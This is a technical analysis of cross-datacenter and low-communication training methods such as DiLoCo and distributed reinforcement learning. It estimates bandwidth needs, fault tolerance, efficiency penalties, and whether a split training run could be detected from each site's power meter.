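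Distance slowed training much more when the network lost data. When the simulated network lost 0.02% of its packets, the small units in which networks send data, the same increase in delay made steps 30% longer with data parallelism and 93% longer with pipeline parallelism. A sender needs at least a full round trip to detect a missing packet, and in this simulation it then resent that packet and everything after it. Li and colleagues observe that packet loss between Meta's regions is more than 20 times as high as within a building.

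These results come from small models or from simulation, and the longest delay in the training simulations was 2 milliseconds, or about 400 km of fiber. They are better evidence about how an operator should arrange a run than about the exact slowdown at a given distance. Software that searched for a better arrangement made the mixture-of-experts model train 9% to 54% faster than with the settings Meta's engineers had chosen by hand, though the gain in the simulation of 100,000 GPUs was only 1% to 8%.

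### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

Nvidia tested a greater distance with real hardware. It trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in one Chicago data center, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The split run kept more than 96% of the original speed. The GPUs did useful training calculations at 51% of their peak speed in the single data center and 49% across the two.

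Nvidia added up the gradients within each data center before exchanging them with the others. It also split the exchange into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were still computing. That probably explains why a 21-millisecond round trip slowed training so little, even though Meta's simulation showed a bigger slowdown from a delay of only 1 millisecond.

The result is encouraging for operators, but it is harder to apply elsewhere because Nvidia did not give the link's bandwidth, the batch size, the time per step or the length of the test. By the exchange-time formula, each site would have sent about 5.4 terabits per step at 16 bits, one sixth of the traffic for a model with 2 trillion parameters. If the link had far more bandwidth than this model needed, the 96% figure would not apply to a bigger model on the same link.

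The test was also small. If it used H100s, it would have drawn only about 2 MW at each site, including cooling. A frontier run with 100,000 GPUs has many more machines that can fail or fall behind, and it may involve more than two sites.

### Congestion where the data arrives

A fast link between sites can still lose data at the far end. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when gradients from a distant site arrive while local GPUs are exchanging data. The local traffic comes in short, intense bursts and usually has priority. The gradients queue in the network switch until its memory is full, and the switch discards the rest.

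In one simulation, with two sites 5 milliseconds apart, a transfer from the distant site lost about 91% of its packets and took 32.5 milliseconds instead of 19.8. Every site needs the complete gradient before it can continue, so one delayed transfer can hold up the whole run.

Switches with more memory reduce the problem. To avoid losing any data on a 400-gigabit link over this distance, a switch would need about 500 megabytes for each queue, which is more than ordinary switches have. Meta and WhiteFiber use special switches with large memories. Scazzariello and colleagues instead store the overflow on other devices at the receiving site until the local burst has passed. In their simulations of realistic training, this shortened steps by up to about 5%, so such collisions seem to slow synchronous training moderately, but not enough to justify abandoning it.

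Commercial evidence about long links is still limited. Haim writes in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* that training across the 83 km link ran at close to single-site speed, but gives no figures for the difference. Haim works for DriveNets, which supplied the network equipment.

### Failures and slow machines

Hardware failures can delay a large run much more than exchanging gradients does. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates from Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 that there was one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every half hour. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that Meta would have one every 18 minutes at this scale.

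In ordinary synchronous training, one failure stops the whole run. The operator replaces the broken machine, reconnects all the GPUs and restarts from the last saved version of the model. Meta needed up to 10 minutes to do this with about 98,000 GPUs. A run that loses 10 minutes out of every 18 spends only 44% of its time training. On 32,000 GPUs, Meta had managed 95% to 97%.

Meta's solution relies on data parallelism. In a test with 98,000 H100s in four buildings, the company ran 12 copies of the model, each on 8,192 GPUs. When the researchers deliberately stopped one copy, the other 11 paused for about three minutes and then continued without it. A system that prevents abrupt changes in power draw added 45 seconds to the pause because all the GPUs had stopped at once. The researchers calculated that a run using this method would spend 80% of its time training. They could run the full-scale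 test only once, and briefly.

The number of failures depends mainly on the number of GPUs, so a run on one campus would have most of the same failures. Spreading the run across sites adds long-distance links, which can also fail. But if each site holds complete copies of the model, the other sites should be able to continue when one drops out, as the 11 remaining copies did in Meta's test.

Machines that slow down without failing, called stragglers, are harder to deal with. In synchronous training, every other machine has to wait for them. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) found that they made 42.5% of the jobs it examined at least 10% slower. Another study, cited in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), found that slow hardware affected 59% of the jobs it examined with 512 to 1,024 GPUs, with an average delay of about 35%.

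Stragglers are more often slow at computing than at communicating, so distance is not the main cause. Adding sites still gives the operator more places to look for the cause. In Epoch AI's example, if one of the 23 sites took 10% longer to process its share of the batch, the other 22 would wait for it at every step, and the run would lose twice as much time as the network was expected to add. The operator could give the slow site a smaller share. It could also let the run continue once 90% of the model copies have sent their results, and add the late results to the next batch. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* considers the second method and concludes that, at realistic failure rates, stragglers do not change its findings about what distributed training can achieve.

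The software for this takes a lot of work. OpenAI's Amin Tootoonchian, in the discussion that Lockwood quotes, said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the same software as GPT-4. It had to change how it managed the state of the run, which is the information every machine needs to continue from the same point. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes near-perfect synchronization as highly effective for today's models but increasingly difficult to maintain as the number of chips grows. That difficulty is one reason for methods in which the sites exchange updates less often.

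### Why operators still prefer a large campus

In Epoch AI's example, the network adds little to the training time or cost, so it doesn't by itself explain why companies keep building enormous campuses. More convincing reasons are that using several sites requires extra permits and software, adds points of failure, and means finding skilled workers in many places.

A single campus is also more flexible. It can run any training method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that need constant communication, such as tensor parallelism or some future technique. Its operator therefore doesn't have to guess which methods will be best in a few years. Epoch AI points to a campus that the developer Crusoe is building in Wyoming, planned at 1.8 GW initially, with a design that could grow to 10 GW.

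Scazzariello and colleagues are less optimistic about single sites, citing research suggesting that no area within a 100 km radius has enough power and cooling for models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This is hard to reconcile with existing campuses, since New Carlisle has more than 1,000 MW of IT power and the largest runs probably need several hundred. The claim may become true of later models, but for now an operator with a campus that size can choose whether to split a run across sites.

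Network cost is a poor reason for a verifier to assume that a run stayed on one campus. Two sites linked at 100 terabits per second or more could train a 2-trillion-parameter model together and lose only a few percent of their speed. An operator that has already paid for such a link might split a run between the sites simply because its free accelerators are in two places.

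## Working out the cost when sites synchronize rarely

Two sites joined by a link of 1 terabit per second cannot train a 2-trillion-parameter model synchronously in five-second steps. They could train it with low-communication training, which would use less than 2% of the link's capacity. This method reduces learning efficiency, and the loss depends mostly on the number of sites. In published tests the loss is negligible for two sites and modest for eight, but it would probably be serious for hundreds.

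### One round of DiLoCo

The best-studied method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) of Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo*. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every site copies the shared model, θ.
2. Each site i trains its copy, θᵢ, alone for H steps on its own share of the text. At every step it computes a gradient gᵢ and applies it: θᵢ ← InnerOpt(θᵢ, gᵢ).
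3. The site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends the difference: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The sites average the differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) ÷ n, where n is the number of sites.
5. An outer optimizer applies the average to the shared model: θ ← OuterOpt(θ, Δ). All sites copy the result and begin the next round.

An optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the parameters. The inner optimizer is AdamW, which most developers of language models use anyway. The outer optimizer treats the average difference as if it were a gradient, and it adds momentum, so that the model moves faster in a direction on which successive rounds agree:

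v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + 0.9v)

Here v is a running total of past differences, which starts at zero, and η sets the size of the change.

The model again has a single parameter, which starts at 2.00. After H steps alone, site A has moved its copy to 1.90 and site B has moved its copy to 1.96. The differences from 2.00 are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. With η = 0.4, the outer optimizer lowers the shared parameter by 0.053, to 1.947. If the average difference is 0.07 again in the next round, momentum increases the change to 0.076. Simply averaging the two copies would have given 1.93 in the first round, but Douillard and colleagues found that this worked poorly over a whole run.

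The difference has one number per parameter, so it is as large as a gradient, but the sites send it only once every H steps. In the main experiment, eight workers, each standing in for a site, trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged differences every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of text and computation. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. Taking eight times as many ordinary steps lowered it to 14.72 but took eight times as long. The experiment showed that rare exchanges can work, though on a model about 13,000 times smaller than one with 2 trillion parameters.

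### Sending the model in fragments

DiLoCo cuts the total traffic by a factor of H, but the sites still send the change in every parameter at the end of each round, while their accelerators wait. The company Prime Intellect used the method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the machines computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing. Synchronization therefore took about 16% of the run.

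*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev et al., 2025) removes most of this waiting. The sites divide the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchange them in turn. With two fragments and H = 100, they send the first at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. The accelerators keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later. The sites also round each number in the difference to 4 bits before sending it.

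In simulations, this method kept accelerators computing 95% of the time with links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, for models of 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Streaming also reduces the extra accelerator memory that DiLoCo needs. DiLoCo has to store the old shared model and the running total v as well as the usual training data, which would add two thirds to the memory needed for the parameters and optimizer. With streaming, most of the extra data can stay in the servers' ordinary memory until its fragment is due, so the accelerators need only about 2% more memory for a model with 100 billion parameters.

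### Letting each site run at its own pace

Streaming DiLoCo still makes fast sites wait for slow ones, and a site that fails can hold up all the others. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes the original method's exchange as "brittle to stragglers" and proposes that sites mix their models approximately instead of bringing them into exact agreement.

Google's solution is Decoupled DiLoCo, which Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. It divides the accelerators into "learners", each with a complete copy of the model. A learner could be a whole site or part of one. A central program called the syncer runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared model.

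In Google's tests, the model has 24 fragments and H is 24, so one fragment is due to be synchronized at every step. The syncer collects it from the learners that are ready, merges their versions, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text since the last exchange, and sends the result back. It can proceed with only one learner but waits briefly for more if there is time. A learner that has been away for a long time copies the current state from a healthy one and rejoins.

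An operator can therefore add or remove sites during a run. Google tested this on a model with 2 billion parameters. Four learners ran throughout, and up to twelve more joined intermittently to imitate capacity that is free only at certain hours. With all twelve, training took 62% of the original time and the model was about as good. Ordinary data parallelism with the same extra capacity took 80%. A cloud provider could bring a site into a run at night, when fewer users need its accelerators, so a verifier can't assume that every site takes part from start to finish.

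### Google's run across four regions

To test the method over real distances, Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight learners: three in the western United States, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Douillard describes these as four regions with 2 to 5 gigabits per second of bandwidth between them. Training steps took about as long as they did with all eight learners in one data center. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 20 times slower.

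Most of that gap follows from simple arithmetic. At 16 bits per parameter, the model's gradient is 192 gigabits, which takes 38 to 96 seconds to send over such a link. Sending one of 24 fragments takes 1.6 to 4 seconds, and the accelerators can keep computing meanwhile. But the comparison favors Decoupled DiLoCo, and the paper itself calls it "somewhat contrived". An operator planning a synchronous run would have arranged much more bandwidth.

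The paper also simulates how much bandwidth a model with 5 billion parameters would need across eight data centers, with one-second steps and accelerators computing 95% of the time. Data parallelism needs 198 gigabits per second, and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84, about 236 times less. Exchanging each fragment every 24 steps cuts the bandwidth by a factor of 24, and sending 4 bits instead of 16 cuts it by another factor of 4. The remaining factor of about 2.5 probably comes from having more time to send each fragment while the accelerators compute.

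Google reports speed but no test scores for the 12-billion-parameter model, so the evidence on quality comes from other models. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo on a trillion tokens, using eight learners, averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data parallelism. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo was 0.2 points ahead on text and 0.9 behind on images. Results were mixed after further training of the 5-billion-parameter models. Decoupled DiLoCo scored higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) but lower on a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4).

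Acker and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, found however that their version of DiLoCo produced worse models than data parallelism. Google's results are more relevant to a large cloud provider, because Google trained bigger models and its engineers helped invent the method, but they also suggest that the method needs careful tuning.

### Useful work when chips fail

Google's strongest argument for the method is that a failure stops only one learner. The researchers simulated runs in which each chip fails about once a year and measured goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps.

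| Method | Goodput with 150,000 chips | Goodput with 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism that stops after every failure | 72% | 27% |
| Data parallelism that continues without the failed group | 88% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with 8 learners | 98% | 88% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with 16 learners | 99% | 93% |

The fairer baseline for the 88% figure is 58%, rather than the 27% in Google's announcement, because Google had already trained Gemini 2.5 on a system that could continue without a failed group of chips.

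The assumed failure rate is also high. Meta's figures imply that a GPU fails about once in three to six years, so 1.2 million simulated chips fail as often as roughly 4 million to 7 million of Meta's would. The advantage for a run on 100,000 accelerators would be much smaller than in the right-hand column. It might still be reason enough for an operator to use the method between sites that already have fast links. Epoch AI gives fault tolerance and the reuse of older hardware as reasons for Google's and Meta's interest in this research.

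### The 2-trillion-parameter model again

Suppose the sites training the 2-trillion-parameter model exchange differences every 100 steps and send 4 bits per parameter. Each difference is 8 terabits. At five seconds per step, 100 steps take 500 seconds, so each site sends 16 gigabits per second on average. Synchronous training with 16-bit gradients needs 6.4 terabits per second, or 400 times as much.

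The average rate is enough only if the sites spread the exchange over the whole round. If they stopped computing to send everything at once, they would need 320 gigabits per second to keep the pause to 25 seconds (5% of the computing time). If they split the data into 100 fragments, they could send one 80-gigabit fragment during each step without pausing.

| Steps between exchanges (H) | Time between exchanges | Bits per parameter | Average bandwidth in each direction |
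|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (synchronous) | 5 seconds | 16 | 6,400 gigabits per second |
| 30 | 2.5 minutes | 4 | 53 gigabits per second |
| 100 | 8.3 minutes | 4 | 16 gigabits per second |
| 300 | 25 minutes | 4 | 5.3 gigabits per second |
| 500 | 42 minutes | 4 | 3.2 gigabits per second |

Simple rounding seems to work down to about 4 bits. In Google's tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, going from 16 bits to 4 raised the error in predicting text by only 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Other methods save bandwidth by sending only the largest changes and keeping the rest for a later exchange.

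One 800-gigabit-per-second optical channel could carry 50 exchanges of 16 gigabits per second at once. An analyst can still use the exchange-time formula to show that two campuses could not have trained a model synchronously. But this result no longer shows that they trained separately, because almost any two large cloud campuses would have enough bandwidth for low-communication training.

### How much learning the operator loses

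Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic measurements, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters with both DiLoCo and data parallelism, using the same amount of text for both methods at each model size. They then compared the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For DiLoCo, they divided the work among one, two, four or eight copies of the model, as if each were at a different site, and merged the copies every 30 steps.

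The largest thoroughly tuned model had 2.4 billion parameters. Its loss was 0.1% lower with two copies than with data parallelism, 0.3% higher with four, and 1.1% higher with eight. Two copies could do better than data parallelism because the outer optimizer helps even when there is nothing to merge. With a single copy, it lowered the loss by 0.4%.

Even these small differences in loss matter, because lowering the loss takes a lot of computation. Charles and colleagues found that with data parallelism the loss is proportional to P^−0.095, where P is the number of parameters. They used 20 tokens per parameter, so computation grows with the square of P, and the loss is proportional to computation^−0.048. Making up for a loss that is 1% too high therefore takes about 23% more computation. Four sites would need about 6% more computation than data parallelism, and eight would need about 25% more.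 With eight sites, a run that would have drawn 100 MW for 100 days would have to draw 125 MW or last 125 days.

Epoch AI derives a higher penalty from the same paper. It estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computation, so the operator would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. This estimate is higher partly because it starts from DiLoCo with one copy, which did slightly better than data parallelism. Epoch AI extends the trend to 10,000 sites and gets a factor of 6. The same trend gives about 2.5 for 100 sites and 3 for 300.

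The figures for hundreds of sites are rough because Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues tried 64 workers on a 150-million-parameter model and gave each worker the same number of steps. Going from 16 workers to 64 quadrupled the computation but left the perplexity almost unchanged. It fell from 15.02 to 14.95 when all workers had similar text, and rose from 14.91 to 14.96 when their text differed. At that size, most of the additional workers' computation seems to have been wasted.

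Splitting training across copies raises loss less for larger models. With eight copies, the gap in loss shrank from 3.9% at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion. This trend doesn't establish that the gap disappears at frontier scale. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to their smaller models imply that DiLoCo with four copies should overtake data parallelism at around 4 billion parameters, but when they trained a 10-billion-parameter model, its loss with four copies was still 0.3% higher. They had predicted the settings for that model instead of tuning them, which may explain some of the difference.

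Exchanging less often also makes the model worse, but less severely. In the 2023 experiments, going from 50 steps between exchanges to 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9%, equivalent to about 1% in loss, while cutting traffic by a factor of 20. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps and found that longer intervals did less harm to larger models. An operator with four sites can therefore choose H = 100 and expect a result not much worse than at H = 30.

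### Why a few large sites do better than hundreds of small ones

The number of sites matters because they share each batch, and a batch's useful size is limited. With 300 sites, each would get only one three-hundredth of the batch. A gradient computed from so little text is a poor estimate of how the model should change, and each site would apply such gradients for H steps before synchronizing with the others could correct the errors.

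DiLoCo eases this problem because it tolerates larger batches than data parallelism does, so the operator can give each site more text per step. This helps more with four or eight sites than with 300, because even a batch several times larger gives each of 300 sites very little text.

Averaging then cancels much of what the sites did separately. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that the differences from separate learners are almost perpendicular, meaning that the learners move the model in largely unrelated directions. The average of n perpendicular differences of equal length is 1/√n as long as each one, so it is half as long with four learners and one twentieth as long with 400. The outer optimizer can restore the length by taking bigger steps, and Google's merging method does this automatically for most of the model. This helped with 16 learners, but Google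 still found that a model with 2 billion parameters performed slightly worse with 16 than with eight.

Each site also needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model, which small sites lack. At 32-bit precision, the parameters and inner optimizer of a 2-trillion-parameter model occupy about 24 terabytes, which would fill 300 H100s (80 gigabytes each) before any training data is loaded. A site with 16 GPUs could hold only part of the model and would have to exchange intermediate results with other sites continually. Pluralis Research has trained an 8-billion-parameter model by dividing its layers among small machines and compressing what they send, but this gives up the long intervals between exchanges that make DiLoCo attractive.

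A cloud provider with four campuses of 25,000 accelerators each has none of these difficulties. Each campus can hold many copies of the model, combine their gradients at every step over its own fast network, and take part in DiLoCo as a single site. The provider would incur the penalty for four sites, even though it was training on 100,000 accelerators.

### The distance to frontier scale

Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, appears to be the largest model known to have been trained with a DiLoCo-family method. Participants trained it over the internet with SparseLoCo, which combines DiLoCo with heavy compression. Epoch AI described the run as under way in December 2025, and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo paper cites a 2026 paper on it by Lidin and colleagues.

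A 2-trillion-parameter model has about 28 times as many parameters as Covenant-72B, but the gap in computation is much larger. If the developers used 20 tokens per parameter, training Covenant-72B took about 6 × 10^23 calculations. This is at the top of the range Epoch AI gives for earlier training runs over the internet. Epoch AI estimates that those earlier runs used about 1,000 times less computation than xAI's Grok 4. The 10 GW run in Epoch AI's other example would take about 80,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B.

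Most of this gap reflects who has used the method so far. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that link several of their own clusters from communities that train models over the internet without central control. The communities are short of accelerators. In late 2025, their largest active network had about 1/300 the training speed of a leading AI data center. Epoch AI expects them to remain behind the frontier for the rest of the decade, even though their runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models.

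A large cloud provider already has the accelerators, so this forecast doesn't apply to it. Its main obstacle is uncertainty about how DiLoCo affects model quality, which no published experiment has shown for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. An operator with fast links between its sites has little reason to risk lower quality on a very expensive run if synchronous training would lose only a few percent of its speed. Low-communication training becomes more attractive when the links are slow, the sites have different generations of hardware, or failures are frequent.

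### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Reinforcement learning, which usually follows the initial training on text, is easy to split between sites. One site trains the model and sends the current version to the others, which use it to generate many attempts at each task. A program scores the attempts, and the training site uses the scored text to make successful attempts more likely. Because the generating sites don't change the model, there are no diverging copies to merge, and these sites don't need to exchange anything with each other.

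Developers often use attempts from a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so the generating sites can keep working while a new version is on its way. If one of these sites fails, the training site receives fewer attempts.

Generating also takes up much of the computing time. A model writes its answers one token at a time, and the accelerators spend more of that time fetching parameters from memory than calculating. In INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI called the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run as of December 2025, more than 800 machines generated attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters. Generating used four times as much computation as training, partly because the system discarded groups of attempts that the model could not learn from. About 80% of the computation therefore took place on machines that never had to exchange gradients.

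For a 2-trillion-parameter model, most of the traffic would be copies of the model itself. If the training site sent a new version every 10 minutes at 16 bits per parameter, each generating site would receive 53 gigabits per second on average. A site where 50,000 accelerators each generated 200 tokens per second, at 4 bytes per token, would send back only 0.32 gigabits per second. The training site can reduce the traffic by compressing new versions, or by sending them less often if the model can still learn from attempts generated by older versions.

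This approach is also untested at frontier scale across distant sites. Prime Intellect used a larger reinforcement learning run for its next model, INTELLECT-3, but carried it out in one place. Generating attempts is much the same work as answering users' questions, so a site that generates them may not show the power rhythm of training. If a run were divided like INTELLECT-2, a verifier who recognized only the training site would miss four fifths of the computation.

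## Comparing the added load at one site with its ordinary variation

Low-communication training lets an operator spread a run over almost any of its large campuses, but it does not reduce the electricity the run needs, and each site must still power its share of the accelerators. Whether the run is detectable from a single site's meter depends on how the added load compares with the site's ordinary variation, which is the spread of its readings when no such run starts or stops. A verifier can detect the run from average power alone if the added load is many times the ordinary variation, but cannot distinguish it from an ordinary rise in demand if the two are about equal.

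### Calculating the added load

For one site:

added load = accelerators × (power in training − power before) × cooling overhead

Both powers are averages per accelerator, including its share of the surrounding servers and network equipment. The cooling overhead is the site's PUE.

Suppose a site puts 50,000 H100s on a training run. At 1 kW each and a PUE of 1.2, they draw 60 MW. If the operator has just installed them, all 60 MW is added load. If they were already answering users' questions at 0.7 kW each, the added load is 50,000 × 0.3 kW × 1.2, or 18 MW.

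Meta's paper *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures for a 150 MW site with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, or about 1.8 kW per GPU. Meta limits each GPU to 1,020 watts, and the rest of the 1.8 kW goes to processors, switches, storage and other equipment. The network connecting the GPUs uses about 8% of the power. Meta planned 0.3 MW for cooling and other mechanical systems for every 2.7 MW of computing equipment, a PUE of about 1.11.

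An analyst can multiply 1.8 kW by the number of GPUs to estimate a run's total load. This overstates the added load at a site that was already busy, partly because switches and storage servers probably draw much the same power whatever the GPUs are computing.

The estimate also depends on the PUE. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives an industry average of 1.56 but only 1.09 for Google's sites. The 60 MW in the example would be 78 MW at a PUE of 1.56 and 54.5 MW at 1.09. The lower PUE is the better guide for a new AI campus.

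The formula includes only the machines in the run, but a new run can also reduce the power drawn by other machines at the site. When a piece of Meta's power equipment reaches about 97% of its limit, the company's software lowers the power limits of the GPUs it supplies. In a test, Ardestani and colleagues cut the limit for one piece of equipment by 22% and started a demanding high-priority job. Servers running lower-priority jobs then drew about 7% less power, and their GPUs stayed capped for six minutes after the job ended. At a site already close to its limit, the metered increase may therefore be smaller than the calculated added load.

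### What the accelerators drew before

The previous power draw is the hardest part of the formula for an outsider to estimate. New accelerators drew nothing. Idle ones draw a little: *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts the idle level of an AI facility at 20–25%. In a simulated 10 MW facility, *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives this relationship:

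average load in MW = 1.20 + 5.88 × utilization

Utilization is the share of computing capacity in use. The facility draws 1.2 MW when idle and 7.1 MW when fully used. At 70% utilization it draws 5.3 MW, three quarters of the maximum, so going to full utilization would add only 1.8 MW.

Serving finished models to users draws more power than idling and probably less than training. In their simulation, Kimpson and colleagues assume that serving uses half of an accelerator's peak power on average, plus a fixed overhead. A simulated accelerator therefore averages 675 watts when serving, about two thirds of the roughly 1,020 watts it averages when training. They chose the serving figure themselves because they had no measurements from a real facility.

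Measured peaks show a smaller difference between training and serving. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud clusters that found about 3% of power capacity unused at training peaks and 21% at serving peaks, so peak power for serving is about 80% of that for training. Average serving power is probably lower, because user demand rises and falls. For accelerators that were serving users, a previous draw of 70% of training power is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but the true figure could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower.

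If the accelerators were already training something else, the new run adds almost no load. This may be common at the big developers, which run many experiments. An operator that switches from experiments to its main run on the same machines may hardly change the meter reading, even if the whole run is at one site.

### Defining ordinary variation

A verifier can measure ordinary variation from a period when no large run started or stopped:

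1. Choose an averaging time, such as an hour, and average the power readings over each hour.
2. Estimate what the site would normally draw in each hour, given its long-term growth, the time of day, the day of the week and the outdoor temperature.
3. Subtract this expected load from each reading.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the differences.

The standard deviation measures typical distance from the average. If the differences follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them are within one standard deviation of zero and 95% are within two. A verifier can express the added load as a number of standard deviations. For example, an added load of 60 MW is four standard deviations at a site where the standard deviation is 15 MW.

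The averaging time matters because fast fluctuations cancel out. If power varied by 30 MW from second to second, and each second was independent of the last, the 15-minute average would vary by only 1 MW. Slower changes, such as those caused by a hot week, would remain. Averaging also explains why Meier and colleagues call the load of AI training "highly variable", while *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* compares it, at hourly resolution, to a large, fairly firm industrial load.

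Ordinary variation can also depend on the time of day. Parshall examined a substation meter measuring a load of about 1 MW, where ordinary equipment caused steps of 30–53 kW during the day. At night, a step of 26 kW was seven to eight times the background noise. A cloud campus may have quiet hours too, so a verifier should calculate the variation separately for day and night.

The site's own fluctuations limit detection more than meter error does. A 0.5% class meter at an 800 MW campus can be off by 4 MW, but most of that error is probably a constant offset, which cancels when the verifier compares one day with another. Parshall found that two meters of this class, on either side of a transformer, agreed to within about 0.02% of the load.

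### How much whole data centers vary

Most measurements of entire data centers come from sites not built for AI. Acun, Maeng and colleagues (2022), in *Carbon Explorer*, used power data from Meta's large American sites. Processor use rose and fell by about 20% over the day, but the difference between the highest and lowest power was only about 4%. At an 800 MW campus, a 4% difference would be a daily range of 32 MW. If the load followed a sine wave, its standard deviation would be about 11 MW before subtracting the daily pattern and less afterward.

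British data show a similar daily cycle. UK Power Networks' *data centre demand profiles* contains half-hourly meter readings from more than 100 company-owned and shared data centers, each expressed as a share of the site's maximum connection. Prismatic Labs' *The Cloud Kettle Index* combines readings from 96 sites between January 2023 and April 2026 and finds that weekday load varies by at most 5.8% across the day. A single site will usually vary more, because averaging over many sites partly cancels out their individual ups and downs.

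Over longer periods, the changes are larger. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) compares a profile based on 57 British data centers with profiles from very large sites in Texas. The British load factor stays above 67%. The Texan sites have stronger daily and seasonal swings, and their load factor is only reliably above 52%. A load factor of 52% means the peak is nearly twice the average. This is consistent with a daily cycle of a few percent, because a single hot day or several months of growth can raise the peak without making a typical hour less predictable.

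Cooling accounts for part of the seasonal change. Ardestani and colleagues recorded higher cooling demand in summer at one of Meta's main switchboards, which distribute power within the site. Short peaks exceeded the planned level. *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026) simulated a full year of data center load and found that cooling and other supporting systems caused much of the seasonal variation. At a campus with 700 MW of computing equipment in use, a rise in PUE from 1.10 to 1.13 would add 21 MW. A verifier can predict most, but not all, of this seasonal change from the weather.

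The older figures may be a poor guide to a campus that serves AI models. In the simulated 10 MW facility, raising utilization from 60% to 80% increases the load by 1.2 MW, or about 22% of the average. The same 20-point swing in processor use changed power at Meta's older sites by only about 4%. If an 800 MW campus behaved like the simulation, its load would rise and fall by about 180 MW each day. Most of that would be predictable, but a 10% error in predicting the swing would leave 18 MW unexplained.

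Mixing different kinds of work should reduce the swings. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) simulated an AI data center using job records from a supercomputer at MIT and records of user requests to Microsoft's language models. The simulation gave user requests priority and ran other jobs on the remaining GPUs. The combined load was smoother, but it still rose and fell steeply over short periods.

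Most of the available evidence on AI campuses of several hundred megawatts is similarly indirect. Vercellino and colleagues measured H100 servers ten times a second but had to simulate the rest of the facility. They note that large cloud companies consider site loads commercially sensitive and so rarely disclose them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) reviewed 160 documents in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* and found that almost all simulations of workload-driven power swings used load profiles that were synthetic or derived from computer activity. In June 2026, the National Laboratory of the Rockies (2026) still listed hourly data center profiles among grid planners' needs. A verifier who needs to know the ordinary variation of a particular campus will therefore have to measure it.

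### A 300 MW run over one, five and twenty sites

If power demand grows 2.2-fold a year, the lower of EPRI's growth rates, the largest training runs would draw roughly 290–430 MW in December 2026. EPRI expects 1–2 GW per run by 2028. These estimates are for the peak capacity of the hardware and buildings, so a run's average power should be lower.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) assumes that very large American data centers draw about 59% of their total power capacity on average, or 70% in a scenario with more AI. At those rates, a site with 1,000 MW of capacity would draw about 590–700 MW on average.

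In a hypothetical case, a 300 MW run is split equally between sites, and the hourly average load at each site ordinarily varies by 15 MW. That is about 2% of the load at a 750 MW site, which is plausible given the evidence on daily cycles and cooling. The total added load is 300 MW if the accelerators are new and drew no power before the run, but 90 MW if they were already drawing 70% of their training power.

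| Number of sites | Added load per site, new accelerators | In standard deviations | Added load per site, accelerators already at 70% | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 MW | 20 | 90 MW | 6 |
| 5 | 60 MW | 4 | 18 MW | 1.2 |
| 20 | 15 MW | 1 | 4.5 MW | 0.3 |

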